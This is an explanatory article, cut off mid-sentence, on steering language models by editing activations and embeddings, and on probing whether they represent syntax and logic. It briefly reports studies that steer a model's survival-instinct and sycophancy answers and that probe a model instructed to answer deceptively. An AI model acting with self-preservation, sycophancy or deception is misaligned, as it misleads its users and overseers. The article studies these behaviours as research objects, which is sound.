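# Steering syntax and logical reasoning in language models through their internal representations

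## What does it mean to steer a language model through its internal representations?

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The familiar ways to change what it writes are to reword the prompt or to train the model further, which alters its weights (the numbers that are set during training and used in every later computation). In steering, an engineer leaves the weights unchanged and edits the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model computes on its way from the prompt to the next word. According to *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers have often tested such methods on a narrow range of behaviours, such as sentiment, safety and personas. Sentence structure and logical reasoning are different kinds of targets.

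### From a token to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step. Given a prompt such as "The dog chased the", the model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table with one vector per vocabulary item. This vector, called the token's input embedding, has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

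The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer first applies attention: for the current token it computes a set of weights over that token and all earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of their transformed vectors, and adds the result to the current token's vector. This is how information about "dog" and "chased" gets to the final "the". A feed-forward block then computes another vector from the current token's vector alone, and adds that as well. If $x^{l-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $l$ at some token,

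$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l, \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

Each layer reads from the vector and adds to it without replacing it, so researchers call the vector the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

The model's final vector at a position is the context vector, $c$. At the last token of the prompt it can draw on everything before it, because attention looks backwards only. The model compares $c$ with a second set of vectors, the output word embeddings, one for each vocabulary item $v$. It multiplies $c$ and $e_v$ number by number and adds up the products, which gives the score of $v$ as the next token. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

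$$P(v \mid c) = \frac{\exp(c \cdot e_v)}{\sum_u \exp(c \cdot e_u)}.$$

The model draws a token from this distribution, perhaps "cat", appends it to the text, and runs again.

Steering can act at three places on this path. It can change embeddings, either the input embeddings before the first layer or the output word embeddings that score the context vector. (The output embeddings are part of the weights, but a steering method applies its change while the model runs, without altering the stored weights.) It can change activations in the middle layers. It can also act after the last layer, on the context vector or directly on the scores, as *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) does.

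The choice of layer matters because it determines how much computation follows the edit. Adding a fixed vector $a$ to the context vector changes the score of each word to $c \cdot e_v + a \cdot e_v$. The second term is the same in every context, so the edit always makes the same words more likely and the same others less likely. This may be enough for a cheerful tone, but it is not much use for grammar, because a word that is right after "the" can be wrong after "dog". An edit in a middle layer passes through later attention and feed-forward blocks, whose output also depends on the other tokens, so the same added vector can have different effects in different sentences.

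### Steering vectors

The simplest edit to an activation $h$ adds one fixed vector to it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ is the steering strength; a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. The usual recipe for $v$ is a difference in means. Collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, run the model on both sets, record the activations $a(x)$ at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

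$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} a(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} a(x).$$

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. They average $(4, 2)$ over cheerful texts and $(1, 3)$ over gloomy texts, so the steering vector is the difference, $v = (3, -1)$. A new text produces $h = (2, 2)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the steered activation is $(2, 2) + (1.5, -0.5) = (3.5, 1.5)$. Suppose also that this activation is the context vector and that the vocabulary has only two words, "wonderful" with output embedding $(1, 0)$ and "dreadful" with $(0, 1)$. Before steering, both words score 2, so each has a probability of 50%. After steering, the scores are 3.5 and 1.5, and "wonderful" has a probability of 88%. With $\alpha = -0.5$, it would have a probability of 12%.

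The gap between the two scores moved by 2, and it would have moved by 2 from any other starting point. This is roughly true of real models too, at least for personality traits. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) put examples of a persona's answers into the prompt of Llama 3.1 8B and steered the model towards the same persona. They modelled the examples as accumulating evidence and the steering vector as a shift in the prior odds that is the same whatever the prompt contains. Across five personas, their predictions correlated at 0.98 with the probabilities they measured on held-out data. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out a drawback of this constant shift, which is that it does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already there.

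Subtracting a second average removes an offset that activations tend to share. Whatever the text is about, activations tend to lie far from zero in some common direction, so the average over any one set of texts consists largely of this offset. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and looked up which tokens each average pointed to. All three lists began with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After the mean over general training text was subtracted, the fantasy vector pointed to "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector to "victorious".

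The first steering papers of this kind date from 2023 and used models that are now old. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", scaled the difference, and added it to the model's activations as it processed another prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2 XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

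But a single pair of prompts contains a lot of accidental content. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. (Later work often cites the paper's 2024 conference version, as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024).) Both prompts in a pair asked the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter that showed a behaviour and the other with the opposite letter, so subtracting their activations cancelled out the subject of the question. The team averaged the differences at the letter and added the result at every position after the user's prompt.

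Steering changed some behaviors more than others. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the answer that showed a survival instinct was 0.28 with the vector subtracted, 0.35 with no steering and 0.63 with the vector added. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the same three figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60. A large steering strength also made the model's free text worse, so the experiments used a limited range of strengths.

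That trade-off persists. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering strengths for four later or similar models to limit losses on three tests of knowledge and common sense to one percentage point. On new questions, only 37.5% of the nonzero settings both kept their effect and stayed within the limit. With a three-point limit, 72.7% did.

### Reading a property and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a noun is singular or whether a statement is true. A property is decodable if the probe predicts it well on new examples, and controllable if editing the activations changes it in the output as intended. Showing that a property is decodable does not show that it is controllable. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers train the probe on the frozen activations of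 an already trained model, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the model's own predictions depend on the information the probe uses. In one experiment that Belinkov reviews, Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap inside a single probe for truth in Google's Gemma 2 9B, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The study decomposed the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked them in two lists, one by their weight in the probe and the other by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13%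 and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Over five repetitions with resampled data, the difference was smaller, with 10.5% flipped for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only features, but the order stayed the same.

The toy model also shows a geometric reason why a good direction for reading may be a poor one for steering. Suppose that within each class of texts the two numbers vary independently, the first with a variance of 9 and the second with a variance of 1. The best linear probe discounts noisy coordinates by dividing each entry of $v = (3, -1)$ by the variance of the corresponding number. The result is $(0.33, -1)$, which relies mostly on the second number, although cheerful and gloomy texts differ mostly in the first. Steering along the probe's direction would therefore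 push the activation towards values that cheerful texts seldom have.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two in three models, holding the side effects on unrelated text constant. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, found almost no correlation (−0.002) between the probe's confidence on a given case and the effect of steering on that case. So a probe that recovers grammar or logic from a model's activations is a reason to try steering there, but only weak evidence that steering will work.

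### A tree and a syllogism

A sentence is more than a string of words. It has parts, and the parts have parts. Shi (2026), in *Lecture 7*, starts from the usual division into a subject, typically a noun phrase (NP), and a predicate, typically a verb phrase (VP). A constituency tree is a diagram of these nested phrases. For "The dog chased the cat" it looks like this, with S for the sentence:

```
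S
├── NP: the dog
└── VP
    ├── chased
    └── NP: the cat
```

The same words in the same order can have different syntax trees. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, open their chapter on the subject with Groucho Marx's joke about shooting an elephant in his pajamas. The hunter is wearing the pajamas if "in my pajamas" attaches to the verb phrase, but the elephant is wearing them if it attaches to "an elephant".

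Logic has a similar separation between form and content. Consider this syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

> All birds can fly.
> Penguins are birds.
> Therefore, penguins can fly.

The first premise and the conclusion are false, but the argument is valid because if both premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well. In "All dogs are animals; all poodles are animals; therefore all poodles are dogs", every statement is true, but the argument is invalid, as replacing "poodles" with "cats" makes obvious. Validity depends on an argument's form, not on its plausibility, which is whether its statements agree with what is known about the world. A model that judges validity by plausibility will get both arguments wrong.

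### Three degrees of control

"Controlling syntax" or "controlling reasoning" can refer to tasks of very different difficulty. The easiest is to set a single label, such as the tense of a verb (changing "chased" to "will chase") or the model's verdict on an argument (changing "invalid" to "valid" for the penguin argument). A label has only a few values, so one direction in the activations might plausibly represent it. But changing a label doesn't necessarily improve the model's reasoning. A vector that only makes the word "valid" more likely would correct the verdict on the penguin argument but not on the poodle argument.

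Imposing a whole syntactic structure is harder. "A nurse opened every window" has the same tree as "The dog chased the cat" but shares no words with it. To produce sentences with that tree, a model has to put each kind of word in its place and end each phrase at the right point. The right choice changes from one token to the next, but a fixed steering vector makes the same change to the model's representations at every token.

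Changing which inference the model draws is even harder. When asked what follows from the two premises about birds, a model might answer from facts about penguins it learned in training. Steering would have to make it derive the conclusion from the premises instead, and do the same for other arguments with different terms and answers. The edit therefore has to change how the model's answer depends on the premises rather than encode a particular answer.

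*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023, presented at a conference in 2024) describes a method for steering a model through its output word embeddings. Han, Xu and colleagues say the method is ill equipped to handle tasks such as syntactic trees and persuasion that involves logical reasoning, because it works on word embeddings and therefore on wording. This leaves open what edits to the model's intermediate activations can do.

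## What can be changed by editing word embeddings?

Han and colleagues call their method LM-Steer. It replaces every output word embedding $e_v$ with

$$e'_v = e_v + \varepsilon W e_v = (I + \varepsilon W)\,e_v.$$

Here $W$ is a square matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix (which leaves a vector unchanged) and $\varepsilon$ is the steering strength. The same $W$ applies to the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million parameters, each embedding has 1,280 numbers, so $W$ has about 1.6 million entries, equal to 0.2% of the model's parameter count.

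Training requires labelled texts, such as positive and negative reviews. An optimiser adjusts only $W$ to maximise the probability of the positive texts at a strength of $+0.001$ and of the negative texts at $-0.001$. A second matrix, with the same sign in both cases, captures whatever distinguishes all the reviews from the model's original training data. After training, the user can choose any other strength $\varepsilon$, positive or negative.

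Suppose the context vector is $c = (1, 0)$, the vocabulary has three words, $\varepsilon = 1$, and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix adds the second number of each embedding to the first. Before steering, all three words have the same score, so each has a probability of one third.

| Word | Embedding | Score | Steered embedding | Steered score | Steered probability |
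|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.67 |
| bad | (1, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.09 |
| the | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.24 |

With $\varepsilon = -1$, "good" and "bad" trade places.

A word's score changes by $\varepsilon\, c \cdot W e_v$, which depends on both the word and the context. If the context vector is $(-1, 0)$ instead, the three words again start out equal, and the same matrix with the same $\varepsilon$ now gives "bad" 0.67 and "good" 0.09. In the context $(0, 1)$, the matrix changes nothing. Adding a fixed vector to the context vector would instead change each word's score by the same amount in every context.

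### An edit after the last layer

Although the definition is about embeddings, the same scores come out if the embeddings stay as they are and the context vector changes:

$$c \cdot (I + \varepsilon W)e_v = \big((I + \varepsilon W^{\top})\,c\big) \cdot e_v,$$

where $W^{\top}$ is $W$ with its rows and columns exchanged. In the example, $c$ becomes $(1, 1)$, and its products with the original embeddings are 2, 0 and 1, as in the table. LM-Steer is therefore a linear map on the model's final vector. Han and colleagues' code in fact applies it there, partly because many models store one table for both input and output embeddings, and an edit to that table would change the input too.

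The edit happens after every layer has finished processing the current token, so it cannot change which earlier words the model attended to or what it computed from them. It can affect the layers' later computation only by changing the generated text. If steering makes the model begin with "Although", the layers process that word like any other and compute how such a sentence continues.

### The theorem behind the method

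Han and colleagues motivate LM-Steer with a theorem about a much simpler generator of text, the hidden Markov model. Such a model is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it emits a word and moves to another state, each with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

In the theorem, a vector $\phi_s$ describes each state $s$. It has a "semantic" part and a "condition" part, which stands for something like style. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

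$$T(s, s') = \phi_{s,\text{sem}}^{\top} A' \phi_{s',\text{sem}} + \phi_{s,\text{cond}}^{\top} \phi_{s',\text{cond}}.$$

The matrix $A'$ lets the semantic part change from word to word. The second term favours states with a similar condition, so a text that starts out rude tends to stay rude.

The theorem also needs three assumptions about the coordinates of these vectors, taken over all states: every coordinate has the same total squared size, the products of any two different coordinates sum to zero, and so do the products of three coordinates if at least one belongs to the condition part and they are not all the same. Now take a language model that exactly reproduces the texts of a hidden Markov model started in one condition. Then there is a matrix $W$ that, applied to the output embeddings, makes it reproduce the texts of the same hidden Markov model started in another condition. (The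 semantic starting point has to be the same, and no entry of the first condition may be zero.)

In the proof, changing the condition amounts to rescaling the condition coordinates at the start of the text. Under the assumptions, neither transitions nor emitted words mix these coordinates with the others. Rescaling them at the end of the computation therefore gives the same result, and a matrix applied to the output embeddings can do this.

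The theorem may not apply to GPT-2, because it takes the probability of a word to be the plain product $c \cdot e_v$, with no softmax. Han and colleagues searched numerically for a hidden Markov model that meets the theorem's assumptions, with 200 states, 20 semantic coordinates and one condition coordinate. In four runs, a measure of how badly the candidate violated the assumptions fell from above 1 to below 0.00001. Such models therefore exist, at least to a close approximation, but the search involved no English text and no trained language model. Other theory in this area is also limited. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the formal guarantees for concepts defined by word pairs, such as male and female, hold only at the last layer.

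The theorem offers little help with nested structure, partly because generating such structure requires memory. In "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", three subjects come first and their verbs follow in reverse order, so the generator has to keep track of which subjects still lack a verb. A hidden Markov model with enough states can do this up to any fixed depth, but not to unlimited depth.

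The plus sign in the formula for $T$ is a more serious problem, because it also affects short sentences. Suppose the condition were "use the tree of *The dog chased the cat*", which should make a verb likely after the first noun and the end of the sentence likely after the second. The condition's effect should depend on how much of the sentence has been written, but in the formula it contributes the same amount whatever the semantic part is. The theorem gives reason to expect that a matrix can control a lasting attribute such as tone, but it neither supports nor rules out control of trees.

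### Detoxification and sentiment

In the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained $W$ on online comments labeled for toxicity, then gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, and the Perspective API, an automatic service, scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity. They report the highest score per prompt, averaged over prompts, and the probability of producing text that scores above 0.5.

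For sentiment, they trained on labelled reviews, generated text in the same way, and used a classifier to count the positive continuations. The last two columns of the table below show the results of steering towards positive text. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 Large predicts the text from the toxicity test, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Method | Maximum toxicity | Probability of toxic text | Perplexity | Positive, neutral prompts | Positive, negative prompts |
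|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (117M), unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| LM-Steer (762M) | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.3 | 90.7% | 41.2% |
| Soft word blacklist (762M) | 0.270 | 0.154 | 18.3 | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| LoRA (762M) | 0.365 | 0.210 | 21.1 | 26.9% | 7.2% |
| DExperts (762M) | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 94.5% | 36.4% |

LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model with little compute, and DExperts is a 2021 method that uses two extra trained models to shift the word scores. When the target was negative text, DExperts did clearly better than LM-Steer. From positive prompts, 36% of DExperts' continuations were still positive, compared with 55% of LM-Steer's.

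The soft word blacklist is the most informative comparison. It learns one number for each vocabulary item and adds it to that item's score at every position, whatever the context. This is also what a fixed vector added to the context vector amounts to. Such a crude penalty brought maximum toxicity down to 0.270, close to LM-Steer's 0.249, so detoxification as this test measures it seems to depend largely on which words the model avoids. The learned matrix points the same way. Han and colleagues extracted the directions that it magnifies most and looked up the matching words, and found "stupid", "idiot", "losers" and the like. (They used the toxicity scorer to decide which end of each direction to list, so the lists lean towards insults by construction.)

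Word choice alone does not explain LM-Steer's results, however. The blacklist was 1.7 times as likely as LM-Steer to produce toxic text. It was also much worse at turning a negative opening into a positive text (25.6% against 41.2%), and its perplexity in the sentiment test was 99, against 41 for LM-Steer. Treating the same word differently in different contexts apparently helps most when the prompt makes the opposite kind of text more likely.

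The absolute numbers are less impressive than they look. Four students compared LM-Steer's output with that of unsteered GPT-2 and judged it less toxic in 24.5% of cases, more toxic in 19% and equal in the rest. The gap is small partly because the students compared single texts, while the automatic measure takes the worst of 25. The automatic scores also depend on when they were computed. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the published texts of one detoxification method with a newer version of the Perspective API, and the method's maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. Comparisons with scores from older papers are therefore unsafe. Comparing the same model with and without steering is better evidence, and it shows a smaller but real effect. For the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, LM-Steer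 lowered maximum toxicity from 0.364 to 0.265 with no loss of fluency.

Stronger steering with LM-Steer brought the usual trade-off of lower toxicity but higher perplexity. On the development set, maximum toxicity was 0.542 at the strength used in training, no better than for unsteered GPT-2. It fell to 0.370 at five times that strength, which Han and colleagues chose for the tests, and to 0.306 at eight times, while perplexity rose from 24.2 to 26.4 and then 31.3.

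A trained matrix can also be transferred to another model. Han and colleagues fitted a linear map between the embeddings of 4,000 words that two vocabularies share, and used it to translate the matrix trained on GPT-2 Large. The translated matrix brought the two smaller GPT-2 models to a maximum toxicity of about 0.31. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) later transferred ordinary steering vectors in a similar way, using a linear map between the two models' output embeddings. If matching the embeddings of words is enough to transfer the effect, much of what $W$ has learned is probably about words rather than how one particular model processes sentences.

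### "Any distribution shift" and the stated limit

Han and colleagues consider a method based on wording poorly suited to controlling syntactic trees or persuading by reasoning, but they ran no experiments on either task. In the same paper, they prove that LM-Steer can express any shift from one distribution of texts to another. These two statements seem to contradict each other, because going from ordinary English to sentences with one particular tree is such a shift.

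They don't, because the proof is about models built for the purpose. For any two distributions over texts of limited length, $D_1$ and $D_2$, it constructs a context vector, a set of embeddings and a matrix such that steering one way gives $D_1$ and steering the other way gives $D_2$. The construction is a lookup table with one coordinate for every possible beginning of a text together with every possible next word. Suppose that after some beginning the word "cat" has a probability of 0.2 under $D_1$ and 0.6 under $D_2$. The embedding of "cat" holds the average, 0.4, at the matching coordinate, and $W$ holds the difference divided by the sum, 0.5. Then $0.4 \times (1 + 0.5) = 0.6$ and $0.4 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.2$, as required. (As in the theorem, there is no softmax.)

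GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so even two-token texts would need about 2.5 billion coordinates, and GPT-2 Large has 1,280. More importantly, its context vectors and embeddings are already fixed when steering starts. The proof shows that the form of the edit excludes nothing in principle, while the stated limit concerns what to expect from an existing model.

The reason given for that limit is a bit too quick, though. As the toy example showed, a matrix can favour different words in different contexts, and a good deal of grammar consists in exactly that. If some direction in the context vector separates "a noun comes next" from "a verb comes next", $W$ can strengthen each expectation where it applies. Following a tree takes more, because the context vector would have to represent how far the sentence has got, in a form that a linear map can use. For a short tree that is conceivable.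 But each tree would need its own matrix, and training would have to find one that works whatever the words are. (In a middle layer, a matrix could also swap who chased whom, but here no layers remain to use the result.)

When a model gives a one-word verdict on an argument, its layers have finished processing the premises before $W$ acts, which limits how $W$ can affect logical reasoning. If the context vector contains some trace of the argument's form, $W$ could use it to raise the probability of "valid" or "invalid". No matrix can recover the form from a vector that contains only how plausible the conclusion is. In a longer answer, $W$ can also affect the reasoning indirectly, because changing one word can change how the model reasons in the text that follows.

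### Later tests of embedding edits

There seems to be no published test of LM-Steer on parse trees or logical argument. *EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists syntactic structures among the uses of its steering software, which includes LM-Steer, but reports measurements only for safety and sentiment. On two newer models, LM-Steer raised the share of non-toxic outputs from 58% to 64% (Gemma 2 9B) and 73% (Qwen2.5 7B). It hardly changed the share of positive outputs on Gemma (from 59.4% to 60.4%), raised it a little on Qwen (from 55.5% to 59.4%), and reduced fluency on both. Contrastive activation addition, which edits a hidden layer, reached 73% positive on Gemma and 66% on Qwen.

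Rules about the form of a text are somewhat closer to syntax. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, tested LM-Steer on Qwen3 8B with pairs of rules about the answer's language, length in words, capitalisation and number of sentences. With LM-Steer, outputs satisfied both rules in 18.1% of cases for one set of pairs and 13.4% for a second set that included rules held out from part of the training. With written instructions, the rates were 90.7% and 71.8%. Radevski and colleagues call LM-Steer a poor fit for such hard constraints because it was designed for soft preferences like sentiment.

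That may be right, but the test is harsher than it looks. They report LM-Steer only on combinations of rules, so it is unclear how well it did on one rule at a time. They also combined the rules differently from Han and colleagues, who add the matrices. To save parameters, Radevski and colleagues stored each matrix as a product of two thin ones, $A_1A_2$ for one rule and $B_1B_2$ for the other, and then added the factors before multiplying:

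$$(A_1 + B_1)(A_2 + B_2) = A_1A_2 + B_1B_2 + A_1B_2 + B_1A_2.$$

The last two terms belong to neither rule and did not occur in any training step. They may account for some of the broken output, which scored 1.3 out of 5 for quality.

The same study got much better results with input embeddings. Its own method appends learned embeddings to the prompt, one for each rule and one that joins them. Training brings the model's output with these embeddings closer to its output with a written instruction. On Qwen3 8B, this method satisfied 90.9% and 76.9% of the same two sets of rule pairs, so using embeddings does not in itself explain LM-Steer's weaker results. An input embedding passes through every layer, and attention can combine it with the rest of the prompt. However, the learned embeddings imitate instructions that the model could already follow, and none of those instructions specified a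 tree.

Input embeddings are not a good source of steering vectors either, even for single words. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) used the difference between two words' input embeddings to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards a target word. A judge model scored the result 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.28 for a vector made from activations. The embedding difference also reduced fluency about ten times as much as the activation vector did.

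Researchers have since controlled grammar by means other than editing word embeddings. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) changed tense and aspect by editing activations. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025), Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues imposed whole constituency trees by sampling many candidate texts and checking them against the target tree.

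The nearest test for reasoning is on mathematics. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector added after the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. By the argument above, this vector can only give each word a bonus or penalty that is the same in every context. Yet it raised the average score on six sets of mathematics problems from 14.3% to 29.4%. Training the whole model raised it to 43.8%.

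The vector worked mainly by making the model start its answer with "To", as in "To solve this". When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the end of the prompt and left the model unsteered, they got about three quarters of the same improvement. The effect in Llama 3.1 8B was similar but weaker, with "Step" as the favoured word. The different first word triggered the reasoning, which happened in the unedited layers. When the team trained a vector for an earlier layer of the Qwen model instead, most layers gave scores between 35% and 40%.

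## Where do language models hold the structure of a sentence?

An edit in a middle layer can change the structure of a sentence only if the activations there represent that structure in some form. To find out whether they do, researchers train probes on sentences that linguists have parsed by hand. Most of this work uses dependency trees, which have no phrases and instead link each word to the word it depends on. In "The dog chased the cat", both nouns depend on the verb, and each "the" depends on its noun:

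```
      chased
      /    \
    dog    cat
    /      /
  The    the
```

### Trees as distances

Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019. A tree defines a distance between any two words, namely the number of links on the path between them, and the probe tries to find the same distances among the activations. In the notation of *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020), it is a matrix $B$ such that

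$$\lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert^2 \approx d_T(w_i, w_j).$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of word $w_i$ at one layer, and $d_T$ is the distance in the tree. The left side is the squared distance between two activations after $B$ has mapped them into another, usually smaller, space. Training fits one $B$ to thousands of sentences, bringing the two sides close together for every pair of words in each sentence.

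Suppose that $B$ maps the five words of the example to these points:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| The | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| chased | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| the | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| cat | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

"Dog" and "cat" differ by $(1, 0, -1, 0)$, which has a squared length of 2, and the path between them has two links. The first and second "the" differ by $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, which has a squared length of 4, and the path between them has four links.

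Squaring the distances matters because ordinary distances can't match most trees. If a verb has three dependents, each is one link from the verb and two links from the other dependents. With ordinary distances, any two dependents would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three points. Squared distances can match the tree because each link is a step at right angles to the others, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squares of such steps add up.

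To recover the tree, an algorithm links the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. In the example this gives the right four links, because linked words are 1 apart and all other pairs are at least 2 apart. Word order alone would give a different answer, because "chased" and the second "the" are neighbours in the sentence but not in the tree. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that a full set of distances corresponds to exactly one tree, but its links have no direction or labels. In "The cat chased the dog", the two nouns are again one link from the verb and two from each other, so their distances don't show who chased whom.

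The polar probe also recovers the type and direction of each link between words. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) trained one matrix to make distances between words match the tree, as before. They also trained it to make the difference vector between two linked words point the same way for all links of one type, and at right angles to the vectors for other types. The vector's sign then shows which word depends on which.

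In the example, let the first axis stand for subjects, the second for objects and the third for determiners such as "the". With "chased" at $(0, 0, 0)$, "dog" is at $(1, 0, 0)$, "cat" is at $(0, 1, 0)$, and their determiners are at $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$. In "The cat chased the dog", the nouns swap positions. The two goals conflict slightly, since the determiners are 2 apart instead of 4. But the linked words are still the closest pairs, so the tree is the same.

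On real sentences, the polar probe's directions separated the types of relation well, scoring 95% on a scale where 50% is chance. The structural probe scored 74% and the raw activations 80%. The polar probe scored 50% on a model with random weights, so it did not learn to parse by itself. Getting the entire tree right is harder. At layer 16, the best layer, the share of links with the correct words, type and direction was 63% in Llama 2 7B, 61% in Mistral 7B and 70% in BERT-large, an older model that reads the words on both sides. The probe worked best with 128 dimensions, far fewer than the 4,096 in a Llama 2 7B activation.

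The probes' errors are systematic. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) put adverbs between a subject and its verb, and a distance of three words lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For links ten levels deep in the tree, the probes did about as poorly as the raw activations. The predictability of the words made little difference. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) found that accuracy also varies widely with the type of relation, in five models of different designs. The probes therefore provide the least reliable targets for steering in long, deeply nested sentences, where control of the tree would be most interesting.

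### Rewriting the tree inside BERT

None of this shows that a model uses the geometry that the probes find. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested whether BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks, does so. They chose sentences with two possible trees, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both of them, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause.

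Tucker and colleagues used gradient descent to edit the model's activations at one layer until a probe decoded the tree they wanted, then ran the remaining layers on the edited activations. With edits based on distance probes, the model's verb predictions tended to match the tree. For the most effective probe, edits toward the tree that calls for "were" significantly raised the probability of plural verbs when made at layers 6 to 14, among others. Results were similar for a second set of sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", which tested the choice between an adverb like "immediately" and a noun or pronoun like "she".

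In the same study, a probe that predicts how deep each word lies in the tree was also accurate, but edits based on it had no consistent effect. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, the edits produced the intended tree according to the probe, but the answers did not change accordingly. It seems that a model's activations can contain a tree that can be edited without affecting how the model performs its task.

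The most effective probe in these tests was nonlinear and had three layers, which gives gradient descent a lot of freedom to find odd activations that satisfy the probe. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) used a more restricted edit in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. They studied sentences like "The skater the officers love ___ happy", where the verb should agree with "skater" and not with the nearer "officers". To choose the correct verb form, a model has to detect that the blank lies outside the relative clause "the officers love".

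They trained eight linear classifiers, at right angles to one another, to tell words inside a relative clause from words outside. At the blank, they then pushed the activation to the "inside" side of all eight:

$$h^{+} = h_N + \alpha \sum_{w} |w \cdot h|\, w.$$

The sum runs over the eight directions $w$, each of length 1, $h_N$ is the part of the activation orthogonal to them, and $\alpha$ was 4. If the model uses this information, the edit should make it choose "are" more often, and it did. In the 12-layer BERT, the edit raised the probability of the wrong verb by up to 14 percentage points, from an average of 8%. The opposite edit lowered it by at most 2 points, because it was already low, but by up to 16 points in sentences that the model had got wrong.

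The edit caused no significant change in sentences without a relative clause, or in those where both nouns had the same number. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. The classifiers were accurate at every layer, but the edits had the expected effect only at the middle layers, 5 to 8. As in the experiments of Tucker and colleagues, the edits changed a single word of output.

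### Copying one coordinate between sentences

The Pythia models, a family of open models from 2023, write text from left to right, unlike BERT. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used them to compare ways of finding syntactic directions on 29 tasks. Each task consists of pairs of sentence openings that differ in one grammatical feature, which changes the correct next word. For example, "The author near the senators" takes "is", and "The authors near the senators" takes "are".

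The edit copies one coordinate from the second sentence to the first. If $b$ and $s$ are the activations at the same position in the two sentences, and $a$ is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

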